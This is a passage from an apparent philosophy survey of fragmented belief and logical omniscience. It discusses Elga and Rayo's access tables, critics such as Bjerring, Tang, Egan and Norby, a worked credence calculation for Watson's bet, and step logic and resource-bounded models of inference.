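Giving Sam one incoherent credence function instead of an access table is harder than it looks, as Elga and Rayo explain. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same option, but if her credences are incoherent, the two descriptions can have different expected utilities. The theory would then need a principled way to determine which description counts, and it isn't obvious what that would be. This problem doesn't arise within a row of an access table, because both descriptions pick out the same set of worlds.

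### Competence in one condition at a time

Elga and Rayo can keep rows coherent without requiring logical omniscience because they follow Stalnaker in separating what a sentence states from the fact that the sentence is true. The solution to Moriarty's problem states something true at every possible world, which is why coherence seems to require omniscience, but whether the sentence is true depends on what its words mean. In some possible worlds, people use "and" so differently that "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is not. An agent who has not ruled out such worlds can have coherent credences and still be unsure whether a logically true sentence is true.

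Elga and Rayo use "logical information" to mean information that "and", "or" and "not" behave normally when applied to certain sentences. A competent agent needs some of this information in each condition, but not all of it. To specify how much, they introduce an obviousness function. For each choice condition c, it gives the set O(c) of worlds compatible with the logical information that is obvious to the agent in c. The agent's row for c assigns O(c) probability 1.

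The obviousness function is locally Boolean if, in every condition c, B0 to B3 below hold at every world in O(c) for all sentences A and B that are salient in c. A row is locally coherent if its probability function P satisfies S0 to S3 for the same sentences. P[A] is the probability that A is true, and ⊤ is a logical truth.

| What must hold at every world in O(c) | What must hold of the probabilities in the row |
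|---|---|
| B0: ⊤ is true. | S0: P[⊤] = 1 |
| B1: "not-A" is true exactly when A is not true. | S1: P[not-A] = 1 − P[A] |
| B2: "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of A and B is true. | S2: P[A or B] = P[A] + P[B] − P[A and B] |
| B3: "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true. | S3: P[A and B] ≤ P[A], and P[A and B] ≤ P[B] |

Elga and Rayo require anyone who understands the three connectives to have a locally Boolean obviousness function. Suppose someone attends to "it is sunny" and "it is windy and rainy", but not to "it is rainy" by itself. She must see that "it is sunny, and it is windy and rainy" entails "it is windy and rainy", but she need not see that "it is windy and rainy" entails "it is rainy". Elga and Rayo accept that a real person would probably have "it is rainy" in mind too. Their general point is that people can attend to a complex whole without attending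 to each part, as one can attend to a forest without attending to each tree.

The two columns impose the same requirement. An access table fits an obviousness function if each row of the table gives probability 1 to the matching set O(c). Elga and Rayo prove that an obviousness function is locally Boolean if and only if every access table that fits it is locally coherent in every row.

Suppose first that the function is locally Boolean. Worlds outside O(c) have a total probability of 0, so only the worlds inside affect the probabilities. By B3, the worlds inside where "A and B" is true are exactly the overlap between the A-worlds and the B-worlds. The overlap can't be more probable than either set, which gives S3. By B2, the worlds inside where "A or B" is true are the union of the two sets, and the usual rule for adding the probabilities of overlapping sets gives S2. S0 and S1 follow from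 B0 and B1 in the same way.

For the other direction, suppose the function is not locally Boolean. Then in some condition c, O(c) contains a world w where salient sentences break the Boolean rule for a connective. For example, A and B might both be true at w while "A and B" is false. Take any table that fits the function and change its row for c so that w has at least 99 per cent of the probability and the old row supplies the rest. The new table still fits, because w is in O(c). Now P[A] and P[B] are at least 0.99, and P[A and B] is at most 0.01. By S2, P[A or B] would have to be at least 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.01 = 1.97, which is impossible. So a table that fits the function is not locally coherent. Elga and Rayo handle the other possible failures in the same way.

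If B0 to B3 had to hold for all sentences, not only the salient ones, the agent would be omniscient about every connection that depends on "and", "or" and "not". To show that the local version avoids this, Elga and Rayo start with a probability function that treats every sentence, simple or complex, as if an independent coin toss settled its truth. They then update each row on its own set O(c). Someone attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy and rainy" has a credence of ¼ that "it is windy and rainy" is true and "it is rainy" is false. Her row meets all the requirements, but she still misses a simple entailment that lies outside her attention.

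Separate rows let the theory avoid the chaining argument. In Maria's example, one row can respect the step from A₁ to A₂ and another the step from A₃ to A₄, without any row respecting the whole chain.

### Frege's contradiction and Dogramaci's cards

Elga and Rayo apply the model to Gottlob Frege, who invented a logical system as a foundation for arithmetic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system was inconsistent. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, implied that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would have to be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

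Frege understood his own system, which in the model means that every obvious inference in the system appears somewhere in his access table. He missed the contradiction because no single row contained all the information, and the row that linked Basic Law V to Russell's case applied only when that case was salient, which it was not until Russell's letter arrived.

Frege was plainly confident of simple claims about his own system, although on Elga and Rayo's account his table must contain rows with low credences in them. They argue that these are compatible because no single row settles what a person believes. Sam, for example, believes that "dreamt" is a word, although one of his rows gives it a credence of 0.05. If a high credence in some row were enough for belief, Sam would also believe that "dreamt" is not a word, and if belief required a high credence in every row, he would not believe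 that it is one. Elga and Rayo propose that it is right to ascribe a set of attitudes to someone when those attitudes would lead to roughly the same behaviour as her table does.

A second objection is that Frege was wrong about sets and not just about words. The claim that every concept has an extension is false at every possible world, so it has a credence of 0 in every row of his table. Elga and Rayo answer that Frege's belief would show mainly in what he said and inferred, and his table can predict those things without giving the claim a credence above 0. A belief can show in speech without being about language, as when someone who believes there is beer in the fridge says so. This reply seems fair, but it makes the link between a table and a person's beliefs rather loose, because "roughly the same behaviour" leaves a good deal to judgement.

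Local coherence is still demanding. Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo an example in which a poker player is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck. She is attending only to the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart", and she correctly gives the first a credence of 4/52, the second 13/52 and their conjunction 1/52. S2 then requires her credence that the card is an ace or a heart to be exactly 16/52. A player who forgot to subtract the ace of hearts would say 17/52, but by ordinary standards this slip would not make her irrational.

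Elga and Rayo concede the point. They call their definition a toy model and expect a realistic account of what is obvious to people to be too messy for a neat formula. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, adds that everyone he knows, including some logically sophisticated people, would fail even this easier test. He suggests measuring competence by degree. This seems the right response to the card player, because she is better at logic than someone who thinks that "an ace or a heart" is less likely than "an ace", yet both fail the test.

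### If the rules are in the fragment, so are the theorems

Bjerring and Tang argue that the theory demands far more than this. They accept for the sake of argument that minds are fragmented and that knowledge of logic is knowledge about sentences. They then consider an agent who has premises S₁ to Sₙ in one fragment, where a conclusion C follows from those premises by a long derivation.

- Premise 1: in that fragment, the agent knows that each of S₁ to Sₙ is true.
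- Premise 2: in the same fragment, she knows each inference rule that the derivation uses. To know modus ponens, for example, is to know that whenever "A" and "if A then B" both express truths, "B" does too, whatever sentences A and B may be.
- Premise 3: a fragment is a set of possible worlds, and the agent knows in it whatever is true at all of those worlds.
- First step: the premises are true and the rules hold at every world in the fragment. The first new line of the derivation is therefore true at every world in it, so she knows that line.
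- Later steps: the same reasoning applies to the second line, the third, and so on.
- Conclusion: she knows C in that fragment, however long the derivation is.

Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce extremely complicated theorems. Fagin and Halpern's clusters had a similar weakness, since an agent drew every conclusion that followed from the contents of a single cluster. Elga and Rayo avoid that result by allowing a row to leave uncertain how the connectives behave. Bjerring and Tang bring it back by adding a general rule that removes the uncertainty.

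Premise 2 therefore needs examining. In Elga and Rayo's terms, someone who knows, in a given row, the general rule for "and" has ruled out every world where B3 fails for any sentences, salient or not. Elga and Rayo never require this, and their coin-toss model shows that their requirements do not entail it. So the argument does not show that their theory makes every competent agent omniscient. But the theory still has to describe a first-year logic student, who learns the rules in this general form and should not come to know every theorem they yield just by learning them.

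One response is to deny that the premises and the rules are ever in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and find it implausible. The usual examples of divided minds involve much larger pieces, such as Lewis's man who sometimes acts as if he is deadly sick and sometimes as if he is perfectly healthy. Elga and Rayo could answer that their rows are not meant to match parts of the mind. A worse problem is that extreme fragmentation does not account for logical competence. Suppose someone knows, in one fragment, that Rome is hot and that if Rome is hot, it has many fountains. If she keeps modus ponens in a different fragment, the theory gives no reason to expect her to conclude that Rome has many fountains.

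Another reply is that the agent knows only particular instances of a rule. She knows that this conclusion follows from these premises, but not that every inference of that form is valid. Bjerring and Tang agree that people often fail to recognise an instance of a rule. They think this usually happens because the person has not grasped the logical form of the sentences, whereas the agent in their argument understands every sentence in the derivation. They also think it arbitrary to deny people the knowledge of general rules that logic students plainly have.

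Elga and Rayo's account of belief suggests a better answer. The student can count as knowing modus ponens because she can state it, explain it and apply it in most cases, even if she has no row that contains every instance. Bjerring and Tang consider a similar proposal from a referee and reply that she could have the general knowledge in their sense too. The hard case is when she is attending to the rule itself. If her row then rules out every world where the rule fails, she knows everything the rule yields from whatever else is in that row.

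To prevent this, Elga and Rayo could say that her row contains only the information that the sentence stating the rule is true. At some worlds, "every" might break its usual logical rules, just as "and" does, so that the sentence is true but one of its instances is false. This would fit the spirit of their theory, but their model covers only "and", "or" and "not", so the student remains a problem for them until someone extends it to "every".

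### The sentence next to the ones in mind

The most natural defence is that the agent is not attending to the conclusion, so she need not see that it follows. Bjerring and Tang test this with a small example. Let S₃ be "S₁ and S₂", and let S₄ be "S₂ and S₃", that is, S₂ ∧ (S₁ ∧ S₂). The agent is attending to S₁, S₂ and S₃ and to the rule for combining them. Since she is already attending to every part of S₄, Bjerring and Tang find it hard to see why S₄ should escape her attention just because it is slightly longer.

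Under Elga and Rayo's definitions, however, the agent can get S₄ right even if S₄ is not salient. If S₂ and S₃ are both salient, S₄ is a direct combination of salient sentences, so B3 covers it. If only S₁ and S₂ are salient, B3 covers S₃ but not S₄. In the case that Bjerring and Tang describe, then, the agent must see that S₄ follows. It is reasonable to expect this of someone who has all the parts in mind, and it requires far less than omniscience.

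If S₄ now becomes salient too, "S₃ and S₄" becomes a direct combination of salient sentences, then "S₄ and (S₃ and S₄)", and so on without end. The agent would be omniscient again if every sentence she saw to follow became salient at once and stayed salient. She avoids this only if her attention has a limited capacity and takes time to move. Elga and Rayo assume that a finite number of sentences are salient in each condition, but they set no upper limit and don't explain what makes a sentence salient. Bjerring and Tang are right to ask for a fuller account, although their example doesn't show that the theory fails without one.

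### Explanation or redescription

Egan also worries that an access table may redescribe what a person does without explaining it. Whatever Sam does, one can write a table that fits, with a high credence for each occasion when he succeeds and a low one for each occasion when he fails. Fitting a table is even easier if values can also vary from row to row, as Elga and Rayo suggest.

Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions must not be too narrow. A good table accounts for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible while keeping its conditions broad enough for the table to be systematic. Jack's table meets this standard because the condition "hears a name, needs an apartment number" covers many occasions. Elga and Rayo deliberately take no view on what in Jack's brain produces the pattern, just as ordinary decision theory doesn't specify what produces a credence of ⅓. A theorist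 can therefore say that two creatures with very different brains have access to the same information.

Their answer explains what makes one table better than another, but it doesn't help predict which crossword clue Sam will fail to solve next. The logical part of the theory is less open to Egan's worry. If a theorist knows that "it is sunny" and "it is windy" are salient to someone, B0 to B3 restrict what she can write in that row.

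Egan also describes a kind of mistake that the fragmented choice rule doesn't capture. He imagines that he has promised to collect his children from school, but the promise doesn't come to mind and he keeps working on his comments. Given the row that guides him, working maximises expected utility, so the rule permits it. But he ought to have remembered the promise. The rule also permits Nadia's walk to the library. An agent's failure to think further can count as a mistake under the rule only if her present row gives her some reason to think further.

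Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments are not psychologically real and that explanations that appeal to them are trivial. His example is Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west and that the two streets are parallel. Magellan has never noticed the inconsistency, because the first two beliefs guide him on some occasions and the third on others.

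The first half of Norby's argument concerns memory. Whether someone recalls a fact depends on cues, on how recently she recalled it and on how often she has rehearsed it. A person who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when she sees the letters "Sal". Two facts can respond to different cues even if the same memory system stores both. There is good evidence, for example, that people have a distinct memory system for facts about animals, but a picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses and none about spiders. Within that one system, someone could therefore hold inconsistent beliefs about octopuses and spiders, as Magellan does about streets. Fragments would have to divide beliefs differently from the memory systems that psychologists have found.

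Elga and Rayo can accept all of this, since their rows don't stand for memory systems. The second half of the argument is harder for them. A fragmentation theorist might propose as a law that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. Norby asks what "active" means. If it means that the fragment is guiding your behaviour, the law amounts to the claim that you will act on a belief when you are acting on it. If the theorist instead lists the real conditions under which people recall and use a belief, we can make the predictions from those conditions alone, and the word "fragment" adds nothing.

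A weaker law, that you will act on a belief in some circumstances, is also true of many mental states that aren't beliefs. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass, and in that conversation you act as if it were.

Access tables avoid the first charge of triviality if the theorist can tell what is salient to someone without first seeing what she does. The table then predicts that Sam will fill in the squares once somebody mentions "dreamt". Because each row is coherent, the table also predicts that an agent with several facts in the same row will act on what they jointly imply, which a list of cues for the separate facts does not predict. But Bjerring and Tang attack the feature that makes this second prediction possible. Each fragment contains the consequences of its contents, so fragments can imply that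 people know more than they do.

The conversation about the gold tooth is a smaller difficulty. By Elga and Rayo's standard, someone who believed in the gold tooth would behave accordingly in many settings, but you do so in only one. The number of settings required is again a matter of judgement.

### Limited processing instead of divided belief

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article in the philosophy journal *Manuscrito*, proposes to explain the same failures without assuming that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. On this view, she misses a consequence because her mind has not carried out the operations that would produce it.

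The article illustrates this with simple machines. The first, which comes from Stalnaker, receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they carry the information about whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on it until an engineer adds a third component that combines their outputs.

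A second machine receives two formulas and checks whether the first entails the second. It repeatedly applies an inference rule to the first until it produces the second or runs out of time. It may have time to get from s₁ to s₂, and on another occasion from s₂ to s₃, but not from s₁ to s₃ in a single run. It then recognises the two shorter entailments but misses the longer one. No coherent probability function guides the machine, so nothing forces it to recognise the longer entailment when it recognises the other two.

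The article contrasts this with an argument against Elga and Rayo, adapted from Bjerring and Tang. If an agent can recognise both short entailments in the same condition, her row for that condition is coherent and so must respect the long one as well. This is correct, but Elga and Rayo require only that each obvious entailment appear in some row, not that both appear in the same one. And if s₁, s₂ and s₃ are all in focus together, expecting the agent to see how s₁ relates to s₃ is a modest demand. The argument would be more damaging with a chain of four hundred sentences, but nobody can attend to that many at once.

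A stronger argument in the article uses Lewis's own example of a divided mind. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this inconsistency by placing the first and third beliefs in one fragment and the second and third in another. But the first and third beliefs entail that the railroad does not run north–south. Since a fragment contains the consequences of its contents, Lewis should have been disposed to deny, in some situations, that the railroad ran north–south. He may never have had any such disposition. This is easy to understand if he hadn't combined the two beliefs. A fragmentation theorist would have to split the fragment again, which leads back towards extreme fragmentation.

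The article defines access by behaviour. A system has access to a piece of information, in a given condition and for a given purpose, if it is disposed to make the relevant behaviour depend on that information. As with an access table, access varies with the circumstances, but access to two facts no longer guarantees access to what follows from them. The logic student can therefore know the general rule for the purpose of stating it, and the premises for the purpose of repeating them, without being able to say whether a distant theorem follows. The article also reports a remark by Soysal that proving theorems doesn't make anyone forget the axioms. On this account, a person can miss a theorem while still remembering the axioms.

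The processing account also has gaps, and the article describes two. First, it lacks a general principle that connects access with belief. Requiring access for every purpose would be too strict, since even Sam would not count as believing that "dreamt" is a word. Second, it needs evidence about how people reason. A machine's designer can decide how many steps it has time for, but psychologists would have to find out which inferences are demanding for people and how many a person can complete.

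The entailment machine either reaches an answer in time or stops. Its design also doesn't determine how confident it should be in the meantime. Before he has solved the problem, Watson has to decide whether to look at the note, so he needs credences and a rule for acting on them. Fragmented decision theory was designed to supply these, and the processing account doesn't include them.

The two accounts could be combined. Elga and Rayo leave the obviousness function open, so a theory of processing could determine what is obvious in each condition, and the fragmented choice rule could then determine what to do. A weaker obviousness function could excuse the card player who says 17/52. It would not help with Lewis and the railroad, because his case involves streets rather than the behaviour of connectives. If each row is a coherent probability function over possible worlds, anyone certain in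 one row that Nassau Street runs east–west and that the railroad is parallel to it is also certain in that row that the railroad does not run north–south.

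## A train of thought as a series of attention shifts

An access table describes a person at a single moment. If Watson stops to think, his table has to change, and Elga and Rayo propose a simple rule for how. Whenever an agent enters a new choice condition c, the rule updates every row of the table with O(c), the logical information that is obvious in c. In each row, it rules out the possible worlds that conflict with O(c) and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds until they add up to 1. P(X | O(c)) therefore replaces P(X) in every row, where P(X | O(c)) is the probability of X and O(c) together, divided by the probability of O(c).

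Standard Bayesian theory uses this operation, called conditionalisation, to describe learning from observation. Here the agent learns by shifting her attention to different sentences and taking in how "and", "or" and "not" apply to them, without observing anything new. Each shift adds to the logical information from earlier shifts, and the accumulated information can settle a question that the information from any single shift does not.

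### Watson's bet

Elga and Rayo illustrate the rule with another of Moriarty's plots. An associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

D = ((S∧¬W)∨S) ∧ (¬(W∧S) ∧ ((S∧W)∨W))

S is "it is sunny", W is "it is windy", and the symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The sentence is easier to follow with names for its main parts:

- L, the left half, is (S∧¬W)∨S. It is true exactly when it is sunny.
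- R, the right half, is N∧M.
- N is ¬(W∧S). It is true unless it is both windy and sunny.
- M is (S∧W)∨W. It is true exactly when it is windy.

So D is true only if it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both sunny and windy. This is a contradiction, so the bet is certain to lose. But Watson can't see this at a glance. At first he has the whole sentence in mind and none of its parts, and local coherence allows him to think it may well be true.

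In Elga and Rayo's account, Moriarty hopes Watson will make a snap decision, but Watson decides to think. He first attends to S and ¬W, and learns how S∧¬W depends on them. He then attends to S∧¬W and S, and learns that L is true exactly when S is. He works through the other parts in the same way until D has a probability of 0 in every row of his table, and he declines the bet.

Elga and Rayo don't give Watson's credence at each stage. The figures in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations from their definitions and their coin-toss model, in which every sentence begins as an independent fair coin.

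Suppose that Watson can have two sentences salient at a time. He then needs seven shifts. Six pairs of sentences each have to be salient together, because each pair combines to form a larger part of D, or D itself. W∧S belongs to none of those pairs, but he has to attend to it once to see how N depends on it. If he works from the whole sentence down to its parts, his credence in D changes as follows:

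| Shift | Salient sentences | What becomes obvious | Credence in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D only | nothing about its parts | 1/2 |
| 1 | L, R | D is true exactly when L and R both are | 1/4 |
| 2 | N, M | R is true exactly when N and M both are | 1/8 |
| 3 | S∧¬W, S | L is true exactly when at least one of these is | 3/16 |
| 4 | S, ¬W | S∧¬W is true exactly when both of these are | 1/8 |
| 5 | S∧W, W | M is true exactly when at least one of these is | 3/16 |
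| 6 | W∧S | N is true exactly when W∧S is not | 3/16 |
| 7 | S, W | S∧W and W∧S are each true exactly when S and W both are | 0 |

D, L and R can be true or false in eight combinations, each with a probability of 1/8 at the start. In the first step, attending to L and R rules out the four combinations in which D doesn't match "L and R". The remaining four now have a probability of 1/4 each, and D is true in only one of them.

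After the second shift, D amounts to "L and N and M". Watson treats these as three independent fair coin flips, so he gives D a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The third shift raises the probability of L to 3/4, because L now needs only one of two coins to land heads. The fourth brings it back to 1/2, since L turns out to depend on S alone. The fifth raises the probability of M to 3/4. The sixth changes no probabilities, because the negation of a claim with probability 1/2 also has probability 1/2. Watson continues to treat L, N and M as unrelated until the seventh shift, when he sees that they all depend on the same two facts about the weather and can't all be true.

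### What order changes

Suppose Watson goes through the same seven shifts in reverse, from the parts to the whole. His credence in D stays at 1/2 for six shifts and drops to 0 at the seventh. In the first six, he learns only about the parts of D, and nothing connects those parts with D itself until he attends to L and R together. Until then, D is a separate coin in the coin-toss model.

An agent who has time to conditionalise on both X and Y ends up with the same probabilities in either order. The new probability of a claim A is P(A and X and Y) divided by P(X and Y) in both cases.

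If an agent has to stop early, the decision can depend on where the agent started. Suppose the bet costs £15 and Watson has an attention budget of two shifts. If he starts from the whole, his credence in D is 1/8, so the bet has an expected payout of £12.50 and he declines. If he starts from the parts, his credence is still 1/2, so the expected payout is £50 and he accepts. In both cases he begins with the same information and follows the fragmented choice rule correctly.

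He declined because D looked like three unrelated claims joined by "and", not because starting from the whole gave him any insight into D. If L, N and M had each been complicated logical truths, his credence after two shifts would also have been 1/8, and he would have turned down a bet that was certain to win.

More thinking doesn't always improve his decision either. At a price of £15, he should accept when his credence is above 0.15. Working from the whole, he would decline after two shifts, accept after three, decline after four, accept after five or six, and decline after seven. At the original price of £5, he should accept when his credence is above 0.05. Whatever the order, his credence stays at or above 1/8 until the seventh shift, so he would still take Moriarty's bet after six.

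The fractions depend on the coin-toss model, which Elga and Rayo use only to show that a competent agent can fail to see that D is false. But Watson needs the same seven shifts before he can be certain from any starting point that leaves open every combination of truth values for the sentences in D.

### What capacity changes

If three sentences can be salient at once, four shifts are enough. Watson can attend to L, R and W∧S; then to N and M; then to S∧¬W, S and ¬W; and finally to S∧W, S and W. The smallest number of shifts for each capacity is:

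| Sentences salient at once | Shifts needed to reject D |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

With a capacity of two and enough time, Watson can settle any sentence built from "not", "and" and "or", because none of these connectives joins more than two sentences. If his capacity were one, he could learn how "not" works but never how "and" or "or" combines two different sentences. Capacity beyond two saves time, but unevenly. Raising it from two to three saves three shifts, while raising it from five to nine saves none.

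Ten places are enough for a single shift because D contains ten smaller sentences. Elga and Rayo point out that all ten must be salient for Watson to rule out D in a single condition. Otherwise his credence in D is at least 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of salient sentences. When n is nine, that bound is only 1/512, but his actual credence is at least 1/8 whichever sentence he leaves out, and he takes the £5 bet.

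These numbers help explain why combining two or three facts differs from combining seven or eight, which Schwarz finds unexplained in the fragmentation models he knows. With an attention budget of four shifts, Watson will reject D if his capacity is three but not if it is two. The same budget would be enough for a shorter sentence at either capacity. The explanation needs both the budget and the capacity, and Elga and Rayo's theory doesn't specify either.

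### The assumption of perfect memory

Elga and Rayo assume that agents never forget a batch of logical information. They describe this as a simplification and say the model could be extended to allow forgetting. Access tables can describe imperfect recall at a given moment, but the rule for thinking includes no mechanism for losing information.

The order of his shifts would matter a great deal to a forgetful Watson, even if he completed them all. Suppose he can keep only the six most recent batches, so he loses the first when he completes the seventh shift. If he started from the whole, he has lost the connection between D and its two halves, and his credence goes back up to 1/2. If he started from the parts, he has lost the information about S and W together, and his credence is 3/16. In both cases he accepts the £5 bet, which he would have rejected if he had remembered all seven batches.

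People usually avoid this by remembering results and forgetting the steps. Before the last shift, a Watson who started from the parts needs only two short facts: L is true exactly when it is sunny, and R is true exactly when it is windy and not sunny. If he started from the whole, he needs only one fact, but a long one: D is true exactly when S is true, W∧S is not, and at least one of S∧W and W is. So a person with a poor memory may have reason to start from the parts, even though the other order changes his credence sooner. A realistic rule would need to let an agent keep a result after forgetting the steps that led to it.

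Perfect memory also makes it too easy to combine what one has learned. Each row is a coherent probability function, so it instantly reflects everything that its batches jointly imply, and one needs attention only to collect the batches. Cherniak's person, for example, wants to check 140 beliefs for consistency. If each belief contains ten connectives, there are 1,400 connectives, and joining the beliefs into one long sentence takes another 139. With two sentences salient at a time, no connective takes more than one shift, so after at most 1,539 shifts the person would know whether the beliefs were consistent as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.

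No real reasoner could count on doing this. She could work through a long sentence piece by piece, but seeing what all the pieces imply together can be extremely hard, and the model assumes that step takes no effort. The rule is therefore plausible for a problem of Watson's size but much less plausible for a long one. Limiting the agent's memory would make the rule more realistic, because she could then combine only the batches she still remembered.

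The rule also assumes that thinking never contradicts something the agent was certain of. Elga and Rayo require every row to give O(c) a probability above 0, since conditionalising on something with probability 0 would mean dividing by 0. This must remain true after each shift. Suppose a friend had convinced Watson that D was certainly true. The first six shifts would cause no trouble, but the seventh would rule out every world he had left, so the rule would give no answer. But logical thought often does overturn firm beliefs, as Russell's letter did for Frege. To describe such a person, the theorist has to leave some doubt in the person's table from the beginning or add a rule for withdrawing a belief.

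### The assumption that every row updates

Egan objects to a different part of the rule. He distinguishes two of its requirements: a good reasoner's current fragment must come to respect more entailments, and all her other fragments must come to respect them too. He calls the second requirement "super demanding" and argues that the first is enough to explain Watson. He suggests requiring only the first for good logical reasoning and treating the spread of information as a separate matter. Alternatively, an agent could do better the more widely her updates spread, with no minimum she must reach.

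Egan is right that Watson can turn down the bet without updating every row, but the "current fragment" he does update has to cover his whole time thinking about the bet. Choice conditions differ in which sentences are salient, so Watson moves to a new row whenever his attention shifts. If each row received only its own batch, nothing would accumulate. His credence in D would be 1/2 when he finished with S and W, and 1/4 when he finished with L and R. More exactly, all seven batches have to reach the row from which he answers Moriarty's associate, but they need not reach the row that guides him at breakfast a month later.

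People also seem to update only some of their fragments when they learn something in ordinary life. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it is Gretl. She presumably learned the name at some point, and if she had updated every fragment then, she could answer both questions. Egan concludes that uniform updating would tend to eliminate fragmentation, and would make it mysterious how people become fragmented in the first place.

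In Egan's other example, a friend of his was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend thought, "I'll just go check my email," and went upstairs to turn on the computer. On Egan's account, the friend had updated the fragment that linked power to the television but not the one that linked power to the computer.

Elga and Rayo's rule doesn't conflict with these two cases directly, because it spreads only logical information. Lucille's rows can still differ about Gretl, and Sam's about "dreamt". But the rule does too little for Sam. Elga and Rayo describe solving the MT puzzle as an "Aha!-moment", in which information that someone already had becomes accessible for a new purpose. The spelling of "dreamt" isn't logical information, so the rule doesn't spread it to any other row. If Sam solves the clue and then stops attending to the word, he goes back to acting on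 his old row, with its credence of 0.05.

Egan's worry does apply to logic itself. Under the rule, once someone has attended to a step of a proof, she has it in every row from then on, so she can miss a conclusion only if she has never attended to some step towards it. But a student may follow every line of a proof on Monday and be unable to see on Friday why the theorem is true, even with the axioms in front of her. Logical information, like the name Gretl, seems to be spread unevenly across the rows.

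Updating every row also strengthens Bjerring and Tang's objection from general rules of inference, because a student's knowledge of a rule can no longer be in a different row from her premises. Suppose a single lecture makes the general rules for "and", "or" and "not" fully obvious to her. Every row of her table then contains them, and she is omniscient about the three connectives whatever she attends to afterwards. Elga and Rayo can avoid this only by denying that attending to a general rule ever makes all its instances obvious.

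They concede in a note that a more general model would probably not update every row, but they don't say which rows should be left out. Egan's chapter suggests that a model of a fragmented person should specify which kinds of input change each fragment, as well as what the fragment contains and which behaviour it guides. With that addition, a theorist could describe a student whose work on a proof updates only the rows she uses in the exam room.

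There can even be good reasons not to spread a conclusion. Egan argues that people who sometimes form beliefs in unreliable ways can benefit from keeping those beliefs separate from their others, so that errors don't affect everything else they think and do. He imagines someone who becomes convinced in a philosophy class that there is no causation and then goes to play billiards. She may do better to let that conclusion guide only what she says in class. The same applies to the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning that might contain a mistake. Elga and Rayo's agents don't need this protection, because the logical information in their model is always correct.

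This complicates Egan's graded alternative, on which wider spread is better. He notes that a person navigating Baltimore doesn't need her beliefs about the layout of New Brunswick, so it matters where information is available as well as how widely. Counting the rows that contain a conclusion would be a poor measure of spread, since one row may cover a single crossword clue and another a whole working day. Egan says it isn't straightforward to compare how much behaviour different fragments guide. His proposal is more realistic than a rule that updates everything, but we can't yet use it to rank two reasoners who have applied the same conclusion to different parts of their lives.

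## What each step costs and how much can be held in focus

Watson needs seven attention shifts to see through Moriarty's bet if he can keep two sentences in mind at a time. Elga and Rayo don't specify in their theory how many shifts he can make or how many sentences he can hold. Logicians, computer scientists and economists have built models that set such limits by making each inference take time or use up resources, or by restricting how many facts can go into it.

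### One tick for each inference

The computer scientists Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed step logic, in which inference takes time. The agent has a set of beliefs at each tick of a clock, and the next tick adds whatever follows from those beliefs by one application of an inference rule. Maria starts with A₁ at tick 0, gets A₂ at tick 1 and A₃ at tick 2, and concludes that Ann is in at tick 3. If she has to act at tick 2, she acts without that conclusion. This family of systems later became known as active logic.

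Because the agent's beliefs are marked with times, it can also reason about what it has concluded so far. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, discuss Robert Moore's example of a man who concludes that he has no older brother because he knows of none and would know if he had one. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis treat "I know" here as "I have already drawn the conclusion". This reading works in Moore's example, but Klassen and colleagues find it inflexible. A chess player who used the same rule after two seconds would decide that there was no threat because he hadn't yet found one.

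The early step logics limited the depth of reasoning but not its amount. At each tick, the agent drew every inference available in one step, and the results were among its beliefs at the next tick. Suppose an agent starts with ten beliefs and has one rule, which lets it join any two beliefs with "and", in either order, or join a belief to itself. It has 110 beliefs after one tick, 12,110 after two and more than 146 million after three. No bounded agent could do all that work in ticks of equal length.

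*Thinking Takes Time*, a 1995 paper by Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis, adds a focus of attention to prevent this. Only the beliefs in focus can serve as premises at a given tick. With two beliefs in focus, the agent in the example forms at most four conjunctions per tick, however many beliefs it has stored. But it can also miss an easy conclusion. If Nadia's focus contains "today is a holiday" and a thought about lunch, she doesn't conclude in that tick that the library is closed, and she keeps walking there.

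Klassen and colleagues report another problem with the paper, raised by the logician Mark Jago. Its agents believe every tautology from time 0, so Watson would already know the solution to Moriarty's problem. One of its versions represents a belief by the set of possible worlds where the belief is true. All tautologies are true at the same worlds, so an agent that believes one believes them all. A focus can't help, because the logic can't put one tautology in focus and leave another out.

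### Inferences with prices

Counting every inference as one time step implies that all inferences are equally hard. In 2018, Sonja Smets and Anthia Solaki proposed that each inference rule should require its own amount of several resources, such as time and memory. *The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) develops the idea and applies it to the muddy children puzzle.

In the simplest version, children a and b both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is muddy. Child b says no. Child a can now work out that she is muddy, because if she were clean, b would have seen a clean forehead and known that the mud was on her own. Textbook treatments assume that a does this instantly.

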